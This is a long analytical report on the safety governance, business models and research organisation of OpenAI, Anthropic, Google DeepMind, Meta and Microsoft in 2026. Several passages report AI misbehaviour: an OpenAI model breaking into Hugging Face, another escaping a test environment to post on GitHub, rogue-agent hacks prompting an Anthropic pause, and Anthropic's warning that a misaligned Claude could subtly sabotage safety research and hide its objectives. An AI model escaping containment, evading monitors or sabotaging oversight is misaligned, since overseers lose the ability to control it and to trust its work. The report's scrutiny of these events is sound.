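Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information was involved, but the firings came at a bad time for OpenAI whatever the reason for them. The researchers had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and Balesni had also led a widely read 2025 paper on the value of chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI had just learned what happens when early warnings don't reach the right people, and some employees will now be more hesitant to raise them.

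### Who could have blocked a release

Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership. In September 2024, Altman left the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the committee gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The committee could therefore hold back Astra.

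The committee has not visibly used these powers. In its July statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the investigation and being briefed regularly on the new controls, and that the company would go through the results with both bodies. In its August statements, OpenAI did not credit either body with ordering the pause. Management had already slowed down, so the committee may have had no reason to step in, but its independence remains untested.

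A veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was never going to release the model that caused it. The new alert rules are more relevant. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, it pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff on call can now halt an experiment without first persuading an executive, whereas the leaders of the Superalignment team had to persuade executives to give them chips.

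### Whether it took an accident

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that what matters is whether labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. OpenAI delayed work on its most valuable future models while its investors were impatient and Anthropic was ahead, which is evidence that a company with a huge consumer business can pause training. Anthropic paused some of its own training about two weeks later, after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

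The less flattering reading is that OpenAI paused training only after its models had broken into another company. It could have isolated its tests better and switched on the monitor in June, at much the same cost, when an internal team had already seen signs of trouble. It also had a warning besides the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had described pausing a different model that escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub.

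For July, the evidence fits the second reading better, but the later decisions are more encouraging. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a test result, before anyone had reported harm from it. In September a model's limited access to the internet led to a four-week stop, twice as long as the August pause that followed a far worse failure. OpenAI seemed to be reacting to smaller problems. Stopping was also easier by then, because Astra was already on sale and attracting more customers than OpenAI could serve.

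Both decisions came within weeks of an accident that frightened the industry and put OpenAI under public scrutiny. OpenAI would face a harder test if an internal evaluation produced a worrying result when there had been no recent accident or public scrutiny, shortly before a major launch, and with a competitor about to release first.

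## Anthropic's choice of business customers over a mass consumer app

Anthropic, the rival that OpenAI was trying to catch in the summer of 2026, makes a family of AI models called Claude. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Anyone can use Claude as a chatbot, and some people pay for a subscription, but Anthropic built its business mainly on developers and companies. Comparing the two labs helps separate the problems that came from running a hugely popular app from those that come with selling frontier AI to any kind of customer.

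### Why a safety lab sells products

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would still develop it. The worst problems may appear only in models close to human ability, in which case researchers couldn't study them on small models. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. Constitutional AI, for example, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly.

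Building frontier models takes a great deal of money. In the 2010s, some of Anthropic's future staff noticed that the computing used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year. If the price of computing halves every two years, keeping up with that growth means spending about seven times as much each year, so a $1 million training run becomes a $350 million one after three years. OpenAI had already found that donors would not pay such bills. A lab therefore needs customers, or investors who expect it to have them. *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's statement about its business model, says the company reinvests its revenue in improving Claude.

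An obvious objection is that a safety lab with strong models adds another competitor to the race it fears. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, writing that it had to avoid speeding up dangerous technology but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. OpenAI has since reorganised itself around coding, largely to catch up with Anthropic. Some critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would stay slightly behind the frontier, then released models that advanced the frontier without acknowledging a change of policy.

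Whether the bargain is good depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other labs do 10 units of safety research a year and would build a dangerous system in ten years, after 100 units. If Anthropic adds 3 units a year but shortens the time to eight years, the total rises only slightly, to 104. Shortening it to seven years reduces the total to 91, leaving everyone less safe than they would have been without Anthropic.

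A given amount of Anthropic's research may be worth more than this assumes, because it uses the strongest models and other labs can copy what it publishes. But Anthropic's essay describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. More alignment research would then achieve little beyond providing evidence that labs should stop, and every lost year would matter. Anthropic wrote that it should act as if this scenario might be true, which is hard to reconcile with competing for the lead.

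Anthropic replies that the race would continue without it. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its own AI development it had handed to Claude. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. According to The State of AI, Anthropic wanted several leading labs in different countries to be able to stop together on terms that others could verify. It would not promise to stop alone, because that would do little except change who led the race.

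Anthropic would probably have achieved little by stopping alone in 2026, when several labs were close behind. This was less obviously true in 2021, when few companies could train frontier models. Anthropic's own success has helped create the competition that now makes stopping alone look pointless.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The company was wary of demonstrating frontier abilities in public, so it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

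ChatGPT had won a huge audience in the meantime. Anthropic might not have won those users by going first, since OpenAI's own staff hadn't expected ChatGPT to attract so many, but it gave up the chance to try. The delay also did less to ease competition between labs than Anthropic might have hoped. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out partly because of rumours about an unreleased chatbot at Anthropic.

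Anthropic probably chose business customers as much because of its circumstances as on principle. Selling to developers and companies suited a small lab that had arrived late, because those customers pay for the chips they use. Anthropic was not the first to sell a chatbot to large companies. *Anthropic joins OpenAI in going after business customers* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported on the business version of Claude that Anthropic launched in September 2024. But Anthropic stayed with this market while OpenAI added a video app, a web browser and shopping, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead to its early focus on business customers.

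### Reliability, engagement and advertising

Business customers arguably push a lab towards better behaviour. Consumers judge a chatbot's answer partly by how it feels, and training on such judgements helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. A company that buys a coding agent runs the code, so if the agent reports that a broken program works, the company finds out when the program fails and may switch to another supplier. The manager who pays for the agent is also often not the person the model would flatter.

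Anthropic makes a similar argument against advertising, which it has ruled out in Claude. If a user has trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic thinks that even ads kept separate from the answers would do harm, because the company would start to care how long people stayed and how often they came back, when the best conversation may be a short one. Anthropic accepts that ads which users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it expects any advertising business to expand once revenue targets depend on it.

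Giving up ads has cost Anthropic little so far. OpenAI's ads were bringing in $3 billion a year at their holiday peak, a small sum next to Anthropic's sales to businesses, and Anthropic doesn't have a billion mostly free users to pay for. It has also kept the option of changing its policy, promising to be open about its reasons if it ever needs to "revisit this approach". The policy would be harder to keep if free use of Claude grew much faster than business sales.

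Charging by use creates a temptation to let agents do more work than a job needs. If a customer pays for all the text an agent reads and writes, an agent that takes 80 steps over a 50-step job could bring in 60 per cent more. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Most makers of consumer apps would welcome that figure, but it doesn't measure how many of the hours were useful. Business customers do at least watch their bills, and they can compare an expensive agent with a rival's.

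The argument's larger weakness is that customers pay only for some kinds of safety. They want an agent that doesn't delete their files or lie about test results. They have much less reason to want one that refuses requests dangerous to other people. A security firm has a legitimate reason to ask for code to attack its own network, but a criminal could send the same request. A cautious model will therefore sometimes refuse the firm, which will see only that the product failed to do its job.

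Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects competition to increase this pressure. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, she asks whether American labs will loosen their limits as customers become able to choose Chinese models that answer almost anything. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem is milder at a business-focused lab, because customers pay for a good deal of reliability work, but it still applies to safety work that no customer pays for.

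### Claude Code, a tool for customers and for the lab

Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code themselves before the company released a preview in February 2025. Inter Capital, an investment site, puts the tool's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credited Claude Code with making Anthropic the clear winner in earning a profit from AI models.

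A coding agent serves both customers and research unusually well. An AI lab's research consists largely of writing software, running experiments and working out why they failed. Training Claude to trace a fault through a customer's billing system also makes it better at tracing one through the software that trains the next Claude. Anthropic's researchers run into the agent's weaknesses every day, and customers pay for the improvements. OpenAI's research benefited much less from Sora or a friendlier ChatGPT.

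Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes.

| Date | Measure | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Code added to Anthropic's codebase | low single digits |
| May 2026 | Code added to Anthropic's codebase | over 80% |
| September 2026 | Code contributions | over 90% |
| February 2026 | AI research and development that Claude led | almost none |
| August 2026 | AI research and development that Claude led | 26% |

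The first two figures are in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the third is in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which summarises a securities filing. The research figures come from Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. The share was about 90 per cent on a looser definition, in which Claude does large chunks under close direction.

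The amount of code has grown even faster, with each engineer adding over 45 times as much a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research sped up by less, because writing code is only part of it. If coding took 60 per cent of the time on an experiment and became 45 times faster, while planning, waiting and checking took as long as before, the whole experiment would be only about 2.4 times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

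Claude is also taking on some of the judgement involved in research. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web.

This makes the business a direct source of research progress, but it also extends the risk to the research itself. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. In its filing, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that Claude now does some of its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or put flaws into later models. It adds that newer models are better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".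 A safety experiment that Claude has subtly weakened may be harder to notice than a crash in a customer's program, because the results may look good.

### The revenue comparison with OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, over 70 per cent higher than OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, OpenAI was also making large operating losses, while Anthropic brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the first half of the year.

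Anthropic reported an accounting loss of about $80 billion. It had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. Mowshowitz explains that very little of the $80 billion was money the company had spent.

A frontier lab can therefore cover its costs without a mass consumer app. But Anthropic's choice of customers may not fully explain its lead. It had an excellent coding model just as companies began to buy agents, while Altman conceded that OpenAI was making mistakes in both products and pretraining.

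Business customers also turned out to be demanding. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 per cent in three months, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He thinks this was partly because people disliked several versions of Opus, one of its main models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers as a risk to its stability. A company can try two coding agents on the same task and move its spending to the better one, which few of GPT-4o's devoted users would have done with their chatbot.

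Business customers put strong pressure on a lab to release models quickly, because a weaker model can lose it sales within a quarter. The lab can therefore estimate fairly well how much revenue it would lose by delaying a release for safety testing. In December 2025, OpenAI feared losing ChatGPT's users to Google, and Anthropic has just as much reason to fear losing business customers to a rival's next coding model.

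### What Anthropic gave up for safety

Anthropic has several times accepted lower sales for the sake of safety or its principles. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes. It offered the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first, giving up general sales while its rivals worked to catch up.

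This caution also protects the business. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A lab whose model helped criminals shut down a hospital network would face lawsuits and lose customers. Restricting a dangerous model may therefore be in shareholders' interests, which makes it weaker evidence that the company is giving up profit than it first appears.

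The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence, because Anthropic lost a very large customer by refusing to loosen its limits. The American military wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced an order for the whole federal government to stop using Claude, and the Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that, however the case ends, other customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

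Anthropic's safety policy has moved the other way. In 2023 the company planned to promise that it would develop models above a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough to proceed. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger other companies' systems already create. If its case relies heavily on that argument, the board and an outside trust must both approve.

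The provision has a sensible justification. If three rivals already sell a model that can help with a cyberattack, a fourth may not make the world much more dangerous, and withholding it would cost Anthropic the revenue that pays for its research. But this reasoning becomes easier to use as competitors become more reckless, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk then looks smaller. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what others release, so each lab could justify relaxing its requirements by citing the other's releases.

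Anthropic replaced a fairly simple promise that outsiders could have checked with a judgement by its own executives. In return, it has agreed to have independent evaluators work inside the company. It also paused some of its training in 2026 after hacks by rogue agents, so it may still pause alone even though it refuses to promise that. Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the general pace of its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

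### What the filing tells investors

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that every company must make before such a sale, Anthropic warns buyers that it does not exist only to make them money. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". (The original wording in 2021, which Willison (2026) found in the company's incorporation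 papers, was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".)

The law requires a balance but doesn't specify what it should be. A director could delay a profitable model without breaching a duty to shareholders, or release it and argue that the revenue serves humanity by paying for safety research. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Mowshowitz finds that, when addressing investors, Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. If Anthropic tells shareholders this, it will find it awkward to slow that work.

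As a practical check, Sharma suggests asking the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could afford one. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Its third-quarter revenue and profit margins imply costs of roughly $15 billion for the quarter, so the cash would have covered about two years of costs at that rate with no revenue. Lasting restraint would be harder because of the company's commitments to buy computing power. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, well above the published range that Forlini found in the prospectus.

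### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance its commercial interests with its public mission. Its five trustees vote as a unit through a single special share, which pays no dividends and which they cannot sell. They are supposed to gain nothing from a higher share price. Their power is to choose directors, and Ortutay describes how the board's seven seats work.

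| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust |
| 3 | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The Trust, if the board's nominating committee agrees |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, so the Trust can fill a majority of the board only if the founders accept the person chosen for the deciding seventh seat. It cannot remove that director without the committee's consent, and it cannot give orders to management. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with a decision would have to go to the effort of replacing directors, and might be unable to replace a majority.

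The trustees' expertise matters as well. Anthropic wants trustees who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2026 it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to general corporate governance but not to AI safety. Trustees who can't judge a technical risk report will depend on the executives who wrote it, much as OpenAI's old board depended on Altman.

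Outside shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, investors who want to do so in court must together hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year beforehand and throughout the case, which requires a very large investment at Anthropic's size. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but the founders are among the people the Trust may need to restrain.

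Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain real control only after enough founders have left. He concludes that until then, the founders and employees together can overrule it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the board reversed its decision to fire Altman. Anthropic's staff could formally side with the founders against the trustees, and many of them own shares that could lose value if a model were delayed.

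## Superintelligence research inside Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google, Meta and Microsoft were all earning large profits before they set up teams to build AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on sales of their AI, but these three companies can also pay for research with income from advertising, cloud computing and office software. In principle, that gives their researchers more time. But the research has to share chips with the older businesses, and all three have reorganised it since ChatGPT came out.

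### DeepMind's years at a distance from products

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. The company had no product or revenue when Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. The founders sold because Google's money would let them concentrate on science. They also reportedly got Google to agree to ban military use of DeepMind's technology.

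DeepMind did some work for its owner, such as reducing the energy used by Google's data centres, but most of its effort went into problems with no obvious buyer. Its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its researchers then built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had struggled with for half a century. DeepMind gave AlphaFold to scientists for free, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with letting the lab's scientists do this kind of research without worrying much about revenue.

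British company filings show that DeepMind took in more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google. Because Google owned DeepMind, these payments are a poor measure of what the research was worth, but they show that the lab depended entirely on one customer.

When Google reorganised itself under a holding company called Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as the self-driving car unit soon did. Senior executives objected that AI was too important to Google and that DeepMind, unlike the car unit, had nobody else to sell to. In 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google. The negotiations ended in 2021 with Google still in control.

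The executives' second objection was hard to answer. DeepMind had avoided having customers so that it could do research, and without revenue from customers it couldn't afford to leave Google.

### The chatbot Google did not release

Google had another AI lab, Google Brain, based in California, which worked more closely with the company's products. Google researchers, including several at Brain, published the Transformer design in 2017. By 2021 the company had used the Transformer to build a conversational model called LaMDA, which it demonstrated at its annual conference but did not open to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted Google to release it, left that year and founded Character.AI.

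Google's fear for its reputation had some basis. When it announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake about a telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. People forgave ChatGPT's errors but expected correct answers from Google.

The search business gave Google another reason to delay releasing a chatbot. Google earns money when people click on ads next to search results, and a chatbot that simply answers the question leaves less room for ads and costs more to run. Waiting was therefore both cautious and profitable until ChatGPT arrived. After that, protecting search meant releasing a chatbot as fast as possible, and the company declared a "code red". A safety advocate pleased with Google's restraint in 2021 would have been relying on a commercial calculation that changed within weeks.

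### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. The two labs had been training separate language models, and the combined lab was to build one family of models, which Google named Gemini.

In a podcast interview in April 2026, reported in The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis said that researchers from across Google were now working toward the same goal, and that the lab had computing power on a scale DeepMind had lacked. In return, he said, it had to "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly". He said colleagues who had worked in technology for 20 or 30 years told him it was the most intense environment they had seen.

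Hassabis presented that intensity mostly as a fact of the competition, but some of his staff were less happy about it. In a Bloomberg report from the year after the merger, summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, two sources said the pressure to make products was tiring people out and that Gemini's early mishaps had made it worse. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he was learning more about launching products and the product teams were learning how unpredictably generative AI behaves.

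In October 2024 Google moved the team that makes the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. Pichai explained in Google's *The AI opportunity* that this would improve feedback, get new models into the app quickly and make the last stages of training more efficient. The move is the opposite of the separation that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, and Google's reasons resemble those OpenAI gave in 2026 for merging its product teams. In April 2025 Josh Woodward, who had overseen NotebookLM, a popular tool that turns documents into podcasts, took over the app, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*.

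The merged lab also became more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher checks on what its researchers could publish, including a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the lab publishing the Transformer paper now. Google DeepMind still publishes a great deal, and its reason for restricting some work is understandable. Hassabis estimates that about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI came from Brain, DeepMind or the older Google Research. That is a boast, but if it's roughly right, Google spent years paying for discoveries that OpenAI turned into a business first. The restrictions help Google, but researchers elsewhere, including those working on safety, get the results later or not at all.

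### More users, and a late flagship model

Gemini has done very well as a consumer product. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*, reports more than a billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October. Google announced only that the app had passed one billion, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are counted weekly, so its lead over Gemini is larger than the two figures suggest. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts towards Google's total but would usually be missing from a weekly one.

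Google's models had a much more uneven year. Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025, then Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. In May, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It was still testing the model in August and had missed three deadlines, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google's strongest model on sale was Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its smaller models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. By December, Google had released Gemini 4 and was back among the three companies with the strongest public models.

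Google's main weakness was coding, where Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put it about six months behind the leaders. An engineer at the lab told Nolan that the mistake went back to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. OpenAI had neglected coding agents for similar reasons, but Anthropic, which had no mass audience to defend, had not.

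Google's focus on chat is only one of the explanations offered for why coding lacked resources, which makes the case weaker evidence that consumer products distort research. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who blamed limited computing power and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders, and four who blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases. A large company without a chatbot could have had all of those problems. The explanations probably overlap, since managers who can't agree will find it easiest to keep funding whatever is already a priority, which at Google in 2025 was chat.

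### Who runs Google DeepMind now

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over Gemini, long-term research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, and reports to Pichai.

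Google DeepMind's researchers therefore work for someone who also has to make a consumer app succeed. Kavukcuoglu is a researcher who has spent 13 years at the lab and started its deep learning team. In 2025 he had moved from London to California for the job of getting Gemini into all of Google's products. Cai reports that even before that, Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, dealt mainly with him, and that people in other parts of Google see him as more interested than Hassabis in making money.

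People familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody forced him out, and that he had been handing over Gemini for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. This is believable given his other interests. He had also fought harder than anyone to keep DeepMind at a distance from products, and he ended up in a role that was mostly about them.

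Several people have a say in where Google's AI chips, called TPUs, go. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final word on major decisions at the lab. He doesn't control the whole supply of TPUs, because Google Cloud and the company's own products need them too. Cai's sources describe tension between the lab and Google Cloud over the chips, and say senior people in the cloud division expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease it. That could mean better planning or more chips for Cloud. Google cofounder Sergey Brin has no executive title, but he has used his influence to direct resources towards AI that improves itself, and he urged key staff to go "all in" on Gemini.

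The future of research outside Gemini is less clear. Gemini's original technical leads, Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left the same week as the reshuffle. Some people on their teams had been unusually free to work on projects unrelated to training Gemini, and Cai found that Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to those projects. Several nontechnical teams moved from the lab into the main company. Google told Nolan that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

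The terms of the 2014 sale have held up poorly. Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned over it, Nolan reports. Staff in London began trying to form a union in May. Anthropic, with far less money behind it, refused similar terms and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Google could more easily have afforded to refuse, but DeepMind no longer had enough influence to make it do so.

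### Meta's new lab and its old one

Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, when Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who made neural networks practical, set up what is now Fundamental AI Research, or FAIR. The lab published its results and gave away its software, including PyTorch, which much of the industry uses to train models. In early 2023 FAIR released the first Llama, a language model that other researchers could run themselves. Meta then created a separate group to build generative AI products, and that group made the later versions of Llama.

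The fourth version of Llama went badly. Before releasing it in April 2025, Meta entered a variant tuned for conversation in LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That variant came second, but the version developers could download ranked much lower when LMArena tested it. Like OpenAI with GPT-4o the same month, Meta had trained a model to please people in a quick comparison and learned too little about how good it was.

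In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, some with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. In August Wang divided the organisation into four groups.

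| Group | Its work | Leader in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Training frontier models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus |
| Products and Applied Research | Meta's AI assistant and other products | Nat Friedman |
| MSL Infra | Computing systems for the others | Aparna Ramani |

Meta's design gives each activity its own group. The people training the models don't work for the head of products, and long-term research has its own leader. FAIR was the weakest of the four groups from the beginning. Wang wanted it to supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs, a narrower purpose than it had in its first decade. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, the product group and the infrastructure group, but none from TBD Lab, which went on hiring.

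Zuckerberg decides who gets the money and the chips, and since he controls a majority of Meta's votes, other shareholders can't overrule him. His executives still compete for both. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted Wang's team to train on Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. The newspaper also reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to move $2 billion from the planned budget for virtual reality headsets and smart glasses to Wang. The researchers seem to have been winning that argument, because Zuckerberg was on their side.

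Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and, unlike with Llama, did not let outsiders download it. Nolan ranked Meta ahead of Google in August. The delay to Google's flagship model helped Meta a little, but a year earlier few people would have expected Meta to be ahead at all. Concentrating money and authority in one frontier group appears to have achieved what Zuckerberg wanted.

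### Why Yann LeCun left

LeCun confirmed in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, and said that Meta would be a partner. He said publicly that he left because his research would have uses in many industries, some of little interest to Meta, and an independent company could spread it more widely.

LeCun was blunter in a Financial Times interview published in January. He said that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its test results a little, that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved, and that management had been choosing safe, proven ideas over better ones from FAIR. He called Wang inexperienced in research. LeCun had reported to Cox, the product chief, before the reorganisation and to Wang after it, and he said that nobody should tell a researcher like him what to do.

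A scientific disagreement lay behind the quarrel over management. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, because text leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by watching the world. He wants to build "world models". Such a system might watch the first half of a video of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table and learn to predict what comes next. It predicts a compressed description of the second half rather than every pixel, so it can capture the ball's fall and leave out the many details that can't be predicted and don't matter, such as the grain of the wood or the light on the wall. A machine that can predict like this could compare the results of several actions before choosing one.

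LeCun's case resembles Jerry Tworek's at OpenAI. In both, a senior researcher wanted a new approach and the company preferred to improve the one it had. Meta may have chosen correctly. Language models have kept improving quickly since LeCun left, including in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a dead end, though it doesn't tell us whether world models would be better for robots. But FAIR existed to explore ideas that Meta's main teams didn't believe in, and LeCun, who ran it for years, concluded that he could do this more easily with money from outside investors. By March 2026 they had put about $1 billion into his company.

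### Microsoft separates Copilot from its models

Microsoft started late because it had been buying its frontier research from OpenAI, under a contract that also kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. Suleyman, the DeepMind cofounder, joined in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI, including the Copilot chatbot and the Bing search engine. He brought most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, with him. In August 2025, his group announced its first large language model built entirely in-house. The group trained the model on about 15,000 H100 chips, far fewer than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

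A new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone. Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. He said it would build "humanist superintelligence". By this he meant very capable systems for particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, that people could keep under control, rather than an all-purpose system with unlimited autonomy. The plan depends on narrow systems staying competitive with general ones, and so far customers have mostly bought general ones.

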